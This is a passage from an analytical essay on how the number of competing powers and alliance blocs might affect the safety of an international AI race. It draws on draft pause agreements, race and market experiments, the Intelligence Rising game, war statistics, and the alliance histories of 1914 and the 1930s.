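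A weaker third country matters less during a short pause, because a developer two years behind with few chips would need a long time to overtake the two leaders even if they stopped advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft deal, likewise puts the United States and China at the head of a wider coalition. It would limit training, and inspectors would verify the limits by tracking chips. The longer such a pause lasts, the more countries come within reach of the frontier. Two governments might be able to keep a two-year deal on their own but need three or four others to join them if it is to last ten years.

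### Threatening sabotage

Without any agreement, a government can also threaten to wreck a rival's AI project. Supporters of this approach call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If each superpower can disable the other's data centres by cyberattack or by force, neither can expect to finish a bid for dominance. To make the standoff safer, supporters propose that the rivals agree on clear steps of escalation, place data centres far from cities and let each other see into them. A state that is behind can still make this threat, but it fails if the leader's AI learns to defend its data centres or if a project is small enough to hide.

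The threat of attack works best when rivals can identify each other. A state has to know whose project to attack, and its target has to know what would provoke an attack. With two blocs, each has one obvious opponent and a few very large data centres to watch. But Chinese companies also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia, and attacking those would mean striking a third state.

With more states, it is more likely that one of them will notice a dangerous project and be willing to stop it. But attacks also become harder to trace, since one state could sabotage another and let a third take the blame. There are also more chances for a false alarm to trigger an attack. Two states able to sabotage each other create two possible attacks, one in each direction, and five create 20. If each attack independently had a 2 percent chance per year of happening by mistake, the chance of at least one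 mistaken attack would be about 4 percent a year with two states and 33 percent with five.

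## Experiments on group size, competition and risk-taking

Race models assume that competitors work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can instead put people in a simplified race, pay them according to how they do and record what they choose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports such an experiment with 340 people recruited online.

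### An AI race between two players

Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

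Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose unsafe development would each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. But a player could win the whole prize by taking one unsafe step against a rival who took none. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, that step carried only a 10 percent risk and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

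Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' risk preferences, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The difference between this group and the others was not statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other traits.

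The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one, equivalent to an increase in probability from 50 percent to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so trailing players were more reckless. This effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. When a player had just chosen unsafe development, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more recklessness.

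Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The type of analysis they had planned allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and just misses significance. It is plausible that players copied their rivals' recklessness, but the experiment does not establish it.

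If the account is right, a bloc that trails its only rival will respond more to how the leader behaves than to the size of the gap. China would be more likely to skip tests after seeing an American developer skip them, and American restraint might lead to some Chinese restraint. However, the players saw each other's choices after every round, while governments can hide a rushed test. A setback also hurt only the reckless winner, whereas a state that feared its rival's AI might escape human control would have an extra reason to want both sides to slow down. Because every player had exactly one rival, the experiment cannot show whether three or ten competitors would have been more careful.

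### Restraint among two, three and four sellers

Most controlled evidence on how the number of competitors affects their behavior comes from market experiments. In a Cournot experiment, each participant plays a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. All the firms do well if they all hold back, but each could do better still by producing more while the others hold back. Economists call successful restraint of this kind collusion. It hurts customers, but the firms face much the same problem as AI developers who would all prefer a slower race.

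Researchers compare the firms' output with the Cournot level, at which no firm can gain by changing its own output alone, and treat output clearly below that level as collusion. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier experiments and reported new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Collusion appeared with two firms but not with four or more.

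The rules of the market explain part of this, because a firm gains more by cheating in a larger group. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, production costs nothing and the firms split the most profitable total output equally. The middle column below shows how much a firm would add to its profit by cheating while the others kept to their shares.

| Firms | Gain from cheating, in this example | What Huck and colleagues found |
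|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | Some collusion |
| 3 | 33% | Output near the Cournot level |
| 4 | 56% | No collusion; output usually at or above the Cournot level |
| 5 | 80% | No collusion; output usually at or above the Cournot level |

Experiments that add firms usually also increase the temptation to defect. Martinez Martinez and Normann designed a repeated prisoner's dilemma for groups of up to nine to separate group size from temptation. They adjust for how much players must value the future before cooperation can last, so that they can test size alone.

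Later market experiments mostly support the original result. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several. Roux and Thöni (2015) found the same difference between two and four firms, and Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found more collusion with four firms than with six, and more still with two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers.

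With more time, two firms move towards collusion much more than four do. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, where earlier studies had stopped after about 50. The first 50 periods looked as competitive as those in the earlier studies, but output then drifted slowly towards the collusive level. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and saw the same drift with two firms. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Cournot level.

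Two AI powers would have far fewer chances to learn restraint. If each released a major model every six months, they would go through 20 rounds in a decade, and in Friedman's markets even 50 rounds were too few for restraint to develop. The market results also suggest that merging ten developers into five would achieve little, since restraint had already disappeared with four competitors. The gain would come from getting down to two. Gan's formal model implies something similar.

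Larger groups collude more successfully if they can punish a cheat directly or communicate. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, note that firms in an ordinary market face the sanctioning problem that Axelrod and Keohane described among states, because raising output to punish a cheat hurts every rival. When Roux and Thöni let firms punish only the cheat, larger groups could sustain collusion. According to Sonntag and Zizzo, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that communication could produce collusion among four or more price-setting firms. When experimenters let groups of two, four or six firms exchange written messages, the number of firms no longer had a significant effect on the outcome.

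The number of states in an AI race may matter less than the number of sellers in a laboratory market where sellers cannot communicate, because governments can talk to each other and target one country with a chip ban. AI companies are more like those sellers, because competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. But sellers in these markets can see the price fall when someone cheats, and a secret training run gives no such signal.

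### Simulations of states

Political scientists have also asked people to play countries. *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody 1963) used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a "man-machine simulation" (Bremer 1970, *National and International Systems*) in which people made the countries' decisions and fixed rules determined the consequences. The players began in two blocs, each led by one nuclear power. Partway through, other countries gained nuclear weapons. Allies then depended less on their bloc's leader, and both blocs became less cohesive.

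By analogy, the American bloc would loosen if France and South Korea built frontier models of their own. The analogy is imperfect because an AI model a year behind the best might not protect a country the way a small nuclear arsenal can.

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that simulates an AI race. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and others play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team can take two policy actions of any kind and decide what AI research to do, in public or in secret. A facilitator rules on the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July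 2024.

Blocs typically formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together without being told to. American companies usually sided with Washington but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and went behind the government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. When the American government and a company became partners, the company often kept the final decision on releasing the most advanced system. A bloc like that would still count as several competitors in the race models.

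In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Trailing players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could only speed up, but a trailing government in this game could also launch a cyberattack or start a war. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up feels justified in attacking because it expects the winner to impose its own values and form of government. In Copeland's terms, the runner-up is a declining pole. The researchers came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise that each side can keep its own system, although such a promise is hard to enforce once one side has won.

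Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. No team ever delayed releasing its most advanced system over safety, though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew the arguments for caution. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to spoil the outcome for everyone, as in Polborn's model.

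The games that went well usually had early coordination between states, or a pause before the last stage so that players could check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the odds are best if governments recognise the danger early, build trust for years and then sign a treaty with strict verification.

The game cannot show whether a multipolar race is safer, because it has only two states. The designers tried adding other teams in early versions and found that those without advanced AI research seldom changed the outcome. But the rules gave those teams few actions, which partly explains the result. A fixed last turn may also encourage betrayal, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by having the race end at random.

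The evidence from these games also depends on the memories of three facilitators, who designed the game, ruled on its outcomes and wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns with words like "often" rather than counts. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. Their choices when playing China's leaders show how people like them imagine those leaders.

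### From players to governments

Experiments can vary the number of competitors while keeping the other rules the same. The finding that two sellers restrain themselves more easily than four is therefore better evidence about the effect of group size than any comparison of two historical periods, where other things also changed. But the participants were strangers who could not talk to each other and played for small sums, so the finding may not carry over to an AI race.

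In the AI race experiment, the prize was £2 and participants could earn at most £5 on top of the fixed fee. They may have treated a 90 percent risk like a 60 percent one because losing a few pounds hardly mattered. A government risking its own population might respond to the odds differently.

A single player can also respond to a rival's move in seconds, and the response can depend on that player's personality. To test whether less empathetic students were more prone to escalate, Schofield (2012), in *Modeling Choices in Nuclear Warfighting*, sorted students by empathy before giving them roles in classroom nuclear crises, one with two powers and another with several. In a government, advisers, agencies and legislatures can restrain a rash leader, but they can also add pressures that a player never feels. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American elections often interrupted a strategy,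 especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat and other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements.

None of these studies varies both the number of competitors and how much each fears the others succeeding. The market experiments change the number of firms, but the firms have no reason to fear that. Players in Intelligence Rising do fear it, but the rivals are always the same two states. A closer test would run Fernández Domingos and Han's race with two players and with several, and make losing much worse in some of the two-player races. If two players with a lot to lose were more reckless than several with little to lose, that would support the fear that merging developers into rival blocs makes the race more dangerous.

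## War statistics on polarity and blocs

Past wars had real stakes, unlike laboratory games, but researchers can't repeat a war as they can a game. Since the 1960s, political scientists have compiled lists of wars going back to 1495 and asked whether fighting was rarer, shorter or less deadly when two great powers dominated. Their answers differ, largely because they count different things.

### Counting wars and counting poles

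Most of these studies use data from the Correlates of War Project, which Deutsch's co-author David Singer founded in 1963. It lists wars since 1816 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Older lists include one by Lewis Fry Richardson, whose arms race model Deutsch and Singer borrowed, and one by Quincy Wright, who used more formal criteria for what counts as a war.

*War in the modern great power system* (Levy 2014, first published in 1983) contains the longest list of great-power wars, covering 1495 to 1975. Levy found that these wars became rarer and more destructive over those five centuries, but not longer. He also found that a new war was most likely to start while another was under way, and that this effect vanished once the earlier war ended. Wars that set each other off are not independent tests of a theory, so a list of thirty wars provides less evidence than thirty unrelated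 wars would.

A researcher also has to choose which measure of war to explain. Frequency is the number of wars that start in a period, and severity is the number of battle deaths. Magnitude is usually measured in nation-months, the sum of the months that each state spent fighting. Two states at war for a year make 24 nation-months, and ten states at war for four years make 480. One system could have many small wars and another a few enormous ones, and calling one of them "stable" does not settle which is better.

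Poles are hard to count, and researchers use different methods. Some rely on historians' judgement. Others calculate each state's share of the great powers' capabilities, which the Correlates of War index measures by population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending. A third group counts alliances instead of measuring power.

### Why the early studies disagreed

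Michael Haas's *International Subsystems* was one of the first tests of how polarity relates to war. He compared 21 historical systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, using Richardson's and Wright's lists of wars, and concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars" than multipolarity. His evidence was thin because he measured as many as 68 variables on those few systems, so some patterns were bound to appear by chance. His count of poles is also open to dispute. He counted three powers in mid-eighteenth-century Hawaii, while Motin (2024) counts four in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*.

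In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the concentration of power among the major states with the nation-months of war that followed, from 1820 to 1965. In the nineteenth century, less war followed when power was evenly spread, but in the twentieth, less war followed when a few states held most of it. Neither theory predicts this reversal. Singer and Melvin Small had already found a similar one for alliances, which tended to precede peace in the nineteenth century and war in the twentieth.

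Bruce Bueno de Mesquita grouped states into poles by their alliances. For the twentieth century, he found that the amount of war over the next five years had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of possible pairs of poles and 0.52 with a recent rise in that number. These correlations account for about 10 and 27 percent of the variation in the amount of war. The results favoured Waltz. In 1978, however, Bueno de Mesquita reported that twentieth-century wars tended to follow a tightening of the blocs, which is closer to what Deutsch and Singer expected. Ten years later, he and David Lalman concluded that the structure of the international system added little to a forecast based on the two states in a dispute.

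In 1985, Levy used his own list of wars to test whether polarity affects war. He found that wars were no rarer in bipolar periods than in multipolar ones but did less damage, whereas Haas had earlier found almost the reverse.

Wayman traced much of this confusion to measurement. He compared eight published indicators of alliance polarization with his own and found that several barely agreed. Singer and Small's indicator rose with one of Bueno de Mesquita's and fell as another rose. By Wayman's measure, the 1950s had the tightest alliance bipolarity of any decade since Napoleon, but by Bueno de Mesquita's they were among the four most multipolar decades, because he counted clusters among all states and the number of states was growing.

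### Wayman's two kinds of bipolarity

Wayman's 1984 study is the most useful for AI because it tested poles and polarization separately. He calls a system power bipolar when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that each can defend itself without allies. He calls a system cluster bipolar when most states belong to two hostile camps and few stand between them. He wrote down his predictions and circulated them among colleagues before looking at the data.

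He measured the distribution of power and alliances among the major powers, of which there were between four and eight, about every five years from 1815 to 1965, and compared each measurement with the wars of the following five years. He counted the system as power bipolar when the top two powers held more than half of the major powers' total capabilities. For alliances, he treated as a bloc any group whose members all had defence pacts with one another, then divided the number of poles (blocs and unattached powers) by the number of major powers. With no pacts, the score is 1. In 1955, the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc and the Soviet Union and China another, so there were two poles among five powers, a score of 0.4.

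Wayman found almost no correlation (0.01 over the whole period) between whether two states held most of the power and whether the others had chosen sides. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had argued, mainly from the Cold War, that two dominant powers draw lesser ones into camps. Wayman suggested that this might be true only when power is extremely concentrated, as it was in the late 1940s. If so, AI blocs may be harder to avoid than the long-run correlation implies, because the United States and China produced about 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

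Power was spread among several states in 34 percent of the years, and 27 percent of the major powers' wars began in those years. Wars were therefore slightly less frequent under power multipolarity, though the gap could easily be chance. However, three quarters of the wars that began under power multipolarity were large, including both world wars, compared with one quarter of those that began under power bipolarity. Out of every 100 wars, about 20 were large wars that began in the multipolar third of the years, and about 18 were large wars that began in the other two thirds. Large wars therefore began roughly twice as often per year under power multipolarity.

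Wayman's explanation is Waltz's point about allies: a great power that can do without them need not follow them into war.

Wayman's alliance results support Deutsch and Singer, but only for the twentieth century. When alliances loosened over five years, less war tended to follow, with a correlation of −0.48. The correlation between the change in alliances and the change in the amount of war was −0.56. In the nineteenth century the correlation was positive, at 0.31, because blocs were breaking up before wars began. He guesses that hostility caused both the breakups and the wars, and that governments expecting trouble left their alliances to keep their choices open. He could not test this because he had no measure of hostility.

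The twentieth-century figures have the same problem. Governments that expect a war look for allies, so hardening blocs may be more a symptom of approaching war than a cause. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained.

Wayman's label of power bipolarity also covers more than Waltz meant by two poles. It applies to about 99 of the 150 years Wayman studied, at most 20 of them in the Cold War. Most of the others come from the era of five or more great powers that Waltz called multipolar, in years when the top two held more than half of the capabilities. The result about the size of wars therefore does not depend mainly on the nuclear age, which is a strength. But it is evidence about concentrated power in general, and only weak evidence about two superpowers.

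### What the distinction changes for AI

Wayman sorted recent European history into the four combinations that his two measures allow. The AI race has a counterpart for each.

| | Loose alignments | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Power spread among several states** | Europe from 1919 until the rise of Hitler. For AI: several countries at the frontier, few firm ties | The Second World War. For AI: several countries at the frontier, sorted into American and Chinese camps |
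| **Power concentrated in two states** | Europe in the early 1970s. For AI: two countries at the frontier, most others buying from both | Europe in the early 1950s. For AI: two countries at the frontier, each leading an allied project |

He called two dominant powers with many independent alignments "the formula for stability in the modern era". He wanted governments to encourage diversity among allies and discourage the spread of weapons that might create new great powers. For AI, this arrangement of powers corresponds to the lower left cell, close to where the world stood in late 2026.

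Wayman's figures count against two popular policies. An American-led project that bound allies firmly to Washington would harden the camps, and Wayman found more war in total where camps harden. Helping France and South Korea reach the frontier would spread power, and Wayman found larger wars where power spreads. Someone who accepts both findings could favour keeping frontier development in two countries while protecting the freedom of hedging countries to deal with each.

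These measures fit AI poorly in some respects. Wayman counted only formal defence pacts, but Britain fought beside France in 1914 without one. AI ties take the form of chip licences, data centres and shared models, so a firm bloc could exist years before any government signed a treaty. The combined share of the top two also does not measure the gap between them. The United States and China together received about 82 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, far above Wayman's cutoff, but nearly nine tenths of that went to the United States.

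These studies also bear only on war, not on loss of control.

### Europe before 1559

Waltz based his case for bipolarity on two multipolar periods that ended in world wars and one bipolar period that did not. Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objected that three cases were too few and that Waltz had not considered other explanations. Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559. He counts several great powers until 1521 and two afterward, when Charles V ruled both Spain and the Habsburg lands in central Europe. The level of instability hardly changed. He attributed this to the offense-defense balance (how much easier it is to attack than to defend), which also stayed about the same.

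In *Polarity and International Stability*, a 1993 exchange, Midlarsky and Hopf agreed that the shift to two powers had made sixteenth-century Europe only marginally more stable. Midlarsky thought polarity matters more when the things states want are scarce. If he is right, it could matter more in AI than it did in that period, at least while advanced chips remain scarce.

Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) raised doubts about Hopf's alternative. Wars in Europe were more common and, on average, bloodier between 1648 and 1789, when defenders had the advantage, than between 1815 and 1914, when attackers did. Fearon argues that this is because decisive offensives make war riskier for the ruler who starts it. Before Napoleon, a king who fought over border fortresses risked losing a province, but later rulers risked losing their capitals and thrones.

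Europe had several great powers in both periods, so the number of poles cannot explain the difference either. Fearon's reasoning is also somewhat reassuring about AI, since a government might hesitate to attack a rival if it could be totally defeated as a result. It is less reassuring when a government already expects to lose everything by waiting.

### The long peace and nuclear weapons

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years after 1945 the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, describes the period since the Second World War as the longest peace between great powers in five centuries. That is true only if one excludes the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought for almost three years. The Correlates of War Project counts China as a major power from 1950, so by its classification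 the two countries now leading the AI race have already fought a great-power war in a bipolar world.

Multipolar Europe also had long periods without war between its great powers, from 1815 to 1854 and from 1871 to 1914. These lasted 39 and 43 years, nearly as long as the Cold War's 46, and nuclear weapons did not yet exist.

The superpowers acquired nuclear weapons within a few years of becoming the only two poles, and there has been no modern bipolar system without such weapons. The years since 1991 help a little to separate bipolarity from nuclear weapons as explanations for peace between the great powers. The Soviet Union collapsed, but the weapons remained and the great powers still did not fight one another. This favours the nuclear explanation, which Waltz had partly conceded by 1988, but does not prove it, because William Wohlforth and others have argued that a single dominant power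 also keeps the peace, since nobody dares to challenge it.

Distance may also explain part of the long peace. Fearon reports that since 1648, states that share a border have been much more likely to fight each other than states that don't. The United States and Russia had avoided war for more than a century before either had a nuclear weapon, apart from a small American intervention in the Russian Civil War. An ocean also separates the United States from China, but Taiwan, where they are most likely to fight, is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

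Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, criticized the realist account more broadly. Realists hold that states must compete because no authority stands above them. Lebow argued that this does not explain well why the Soviet Union gave up its empire and its rank as a superpower, or why 26 countries, from Iceland to New Zealand, had formed what he called a pluralist security community, in which members no longer expect to fight one another. He argued that leaders on both sides of the Cold War had feared where their rivalry would take them and had set out to change it.

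Realists disagreed about when bipolarity ended. In 1993, two years after the Soviet collapse, Waltz still considered the world bipolar because Russia could defend itself and no new great power had appeared. The theory he founded is hard to test when he dates its main case so loosely.

Lebow's evidence is incomplete because most members of his security community were American allies, and a dominant ally might have kept the peace among them without any change in attitudes. His argument still matters for AI because it treats the intensity of a rivalry as something leaders can lower, a possibility that structural theories leave much less room for.

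### Whether the world is bipolar again

Even if bipolarity affects the risk of war, researchers still have to establish that the world is bipolar today. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) tested which measures of power identify the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. She then used those measures to set the thresholds a state must pass to count as a great power today.

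The thresholds for great-power status are lower than most commentators assume. Past great powers often competed hard with only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output. The Soviet Union had about 44 percent of American output at its peak and kept American diplomats and soldiers busy for decades. China exceeds the Soviet peak on most of Lind's measures. Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers but not the armed forces, while India and Russia fall far short on military spending. Lind therefore counts two great powers, the United States and China. She made the same case for a wider audience in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025).

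Analysts disagree about how many great powers there are today. The Stimson Center sees an unbalanced multipolar world, and some scholars think the United States still has no equal. Motin counts Russia as a third great power because of its army, arms industry and nuclear arsenal. He thinks three is the worst number because any two powers can combine to crush the third, and no fourth power can restore the balance. He supports this with three ancient systems, among them the Mediterranean after Alexander the Great and China's Three Kingdoms, each of which saw major wars between its great powers. Because he chose only systems with three powers, they cannot show that systems of two or five would have been more peaceful.

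The dispute over poles can distract from changes in alignment. According to the Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon*, only the United States has the power to challenge China in Asia, and every American ally there except Thailand is more closely aligned with Washington than at any time since the Cold War. In Wayman's terms, power is concentrated in two states and the camps around them are hardening. In his twentieth-century data, more war tended to follow when camps hardened.

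Lind expects little calm in a bipolar world. She blames the return of bipolarity for worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and cites Barry Posen's description of bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction".

Lind's benchmark gives mixed results for AI. In 2025, China released 60 percent as many notable models as the United States, well above the ratio at which past great powers competed, but it has about 14 percent as much AI computing capacity, well below that ratio. Economic output can pay for almost any kind of power, while computing capacity is a narrower asset whose value depends on how well developers use it. Lind could check her thresholds against 170 years of great powers, but there is not yet a list of past AI powers to check them against.

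## Chain-ganging and buck-passing among allies

Wayman's figures link opposed camps to war but don't show how an alliance could cause one. Waltz thought allies in a multipolar world make one of two opposite mistakes. In chain-ganging, which he blamed for the First World War, they drag each other into a conflict. In buck-passing, which he blamed for the Second, each leaves the others to stop an aggressor.

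In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) objected that a theory predicting both a policy and its opposite does not help a government decide which mistake to guard against. They added political scientist Robert Jervis's idea that states behave differently depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

If leaders expect attackers to win quickly, they have to help an ally at once and with full strength, because the ally could collapse within weeks. They have no time to ask whether it started the quarrel. If leaders expect defenders to hold, waiting seems to carry little risk, because the ally will probably survive on its own and even a victorious aggressor will come out of the war exhausted. Like Waltz, Christensen and Snyder expect neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing in a world of two great powers.

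Allies act on what their leaders believe about how easy attack will be, and Christensen and Snyder think those beliefs were almost exactly wrong before both world wars. Before 1914, leaders expected short wars because recent European wars had often been short and because generals who favoured attack had escaped civilian control. In the late 1930s, they expected another stalemate like that of 1914–18, just as tanks and aircraft were making attack easier.

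### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Many leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia, but Russia might defend the Serbs, so they first asked Germany for help. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, promised support whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do, an assurance that historians call the blank cheque. Vienna wrote an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse and delivered it on 23 July. Serbia accepted almost all of it, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. By 1 August Germany was at war with Russia. On 4 August German troops entered Belgium on their way to France, and Britain declared war on Germany.

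Germany's war plan turned a quarrel in the Balkans into a war in the west because it called for defeating France before turning on Russia. German planners chose this order partly because they greatly overestimated how easily France could break through German defences. Sending most of the army west also left Germany weak in the east, so it depended more on Austria-Hungary.

Russia is the best evidence for the theory, because its policy changed along with its beliefs. In 1910 its officers refused to promise a quick attack on Germany, saying that their offensive would have to start two weeks after the French one. From about 1911 they expected the war in the west to be decided within weeks and feared that a beaten France would make a separate peace. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized. The Germans moved two army corps from the west to meet the attack,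 which may have helped France slightly. They also destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

France also became more willing to back Russia. It gave Russia little support in a Balkan crisis in 1909, but in 1912 its defence minister complained that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria's mobilization. Christensen and Snyder attribute this mainly to a French belief, formed in a dispute with Germany over Morocco in 1911, that war with Germany was close to inevitable. Faith in the offensive was only one reason. Britain, protected by the Channel, committed about four divisions at first and hoped to finish the war with the strongest army.

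### Germany's opponents in the 1930s

Twenty years later the same powers faced Germany again, and each tried to leave most of the fighting to others. In September 1938 Hitler demanded part of Czechoslovakia, which had 34 good divisions and strong border fortifications. Attacking Czechoslovakia would have taken most of the German army and left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany's defensive line was only 5 percent complete. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia, but Britain offered no help and France did not fight.

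A year later France did declare war, over Poland, although its position was much worse. Germany had increased the bunkers on its western line from 517 to 11,283 and the divisions available there from 8 to 35. But Britain's attitude had improved. It had guaranteed Poland and begun to enlarge its army, so French leaders could expect British troops to share the burden of a long defensive war. Britain still had only about ten divisions in France when Germany attacked in the west in May 1940.

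Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time even without him. He said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire, and when France fell the next year he asked whether the French couldn't have put up any resistance at all. The caution of Hitler's opponents helped him because he could defeat isolated countries one at a time.

Christensen and Snyder consider other explanations for this caution. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union does not explain it, since republican France had allied with the tsar before 1914. Nor does fear of casualties explain why France guaranteed Poland instead of standing aside and hoping Hitler would turn east.

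But their own evidence shows that the belief in defence was partly an excuse. The French chief of staff told French politicians that attacking the German line would be as bloody as the Somme, but in the same crisis he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. In Britain, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart first decided that his country should avoid a large land war and only later developed the theory that defenders could stop tanks. If leaders choose their beliefs to suit their policies, those beliefs explain less than the theory requires.

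The result also depends on whether the aggressor shares this confidence in defence. In the late 1880s Germany thought each of its neighbours too well defended to conquer, and there was no war. In the 1930s confidence in defence was dangerous because Hitler was less confident in it than the countries he meant to attack.

### Whether allies really drag each other into war

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, rejects the logic of chain-ganging and denies that it caused the war of 1914. Chain-ganging requires a peaceful ally that follows an aggressive one into war against its will. According to 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, Germany was not such an ally. When its ambassador in Vienna reported that he had advised caution, the Kaiser wrote in the margin, "Who authorized him to act that way?" Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped either to split France from Russia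 or to fight before Russia grew stronger. Berlin tried to restrain Vienna only when it became clear that Britain would fight, and by then it was too late.

Italy is another problem for the theory. It was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914, so an alliance did not oblige a government to go to war if it saw better options.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, disputes the view that German leaders expected a quick victory. He argues that they wanted to dominate Europe and knew that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. This weakens Christensen and Snyder's account of Germany, but the change in Russian policy still needs explaining.

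In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder reply that Tierney misread them, and that they had tried to explain only why some wars spread across Europe, not why wars begin. That narrower claim is easier to defend. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, notes that on 5 July German leaders did not think a general war was probable. They expected a quick Austrian strike and thought Russia was not ready to fight. The alliances help explain why they were wrong.

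Gartzke and Lupu (2012) add a reason why this mattered. Trade tied the western powers closely together, and they had settled most of their earlier crises without fighting. But they had promised to support eastern allies that had weaker economic reasons to keep the peace, which gave those allies influence over whether the western powers went to war.

War statistics also support the narrower claim. Vasquez and Rundlett, in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, argue that a war without alliances would not grow beyond two states. According to Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, they studied 35 wars with three or more states and 55 with two, from 1816 to 2007. Alliances preceded 91 percent of the multiparty wars and 58 percent of the two-state wars. So about half of the 64 wars preceded by an alliance grew beyond two states, compared with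 about 3 of the 26 wars without one. As with Wayman's correlations, part of the difference may come from governments seeking allies when they already expected war.

Evidence that small allies drag a superpower into war is much thinner. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined 65 years of American military conflicts, during which the country had more than 60 formal allies. He found five possible cases of entanglement, all doubtful, and at least four in which allies kept the United States from escalating. In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) think concern for allies contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, but they know of no case in which the United States fought for an ally that had taken risks because it counted on American protection.

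These American cases are consistent with Christensen and Snyder's theory, which predicts little chain-ganging by a state that can survive without its allies. They mean that the danger depends more on how badly a state needs its partner than on whether the two have signed a treaty.

### Leaving AI safety to others

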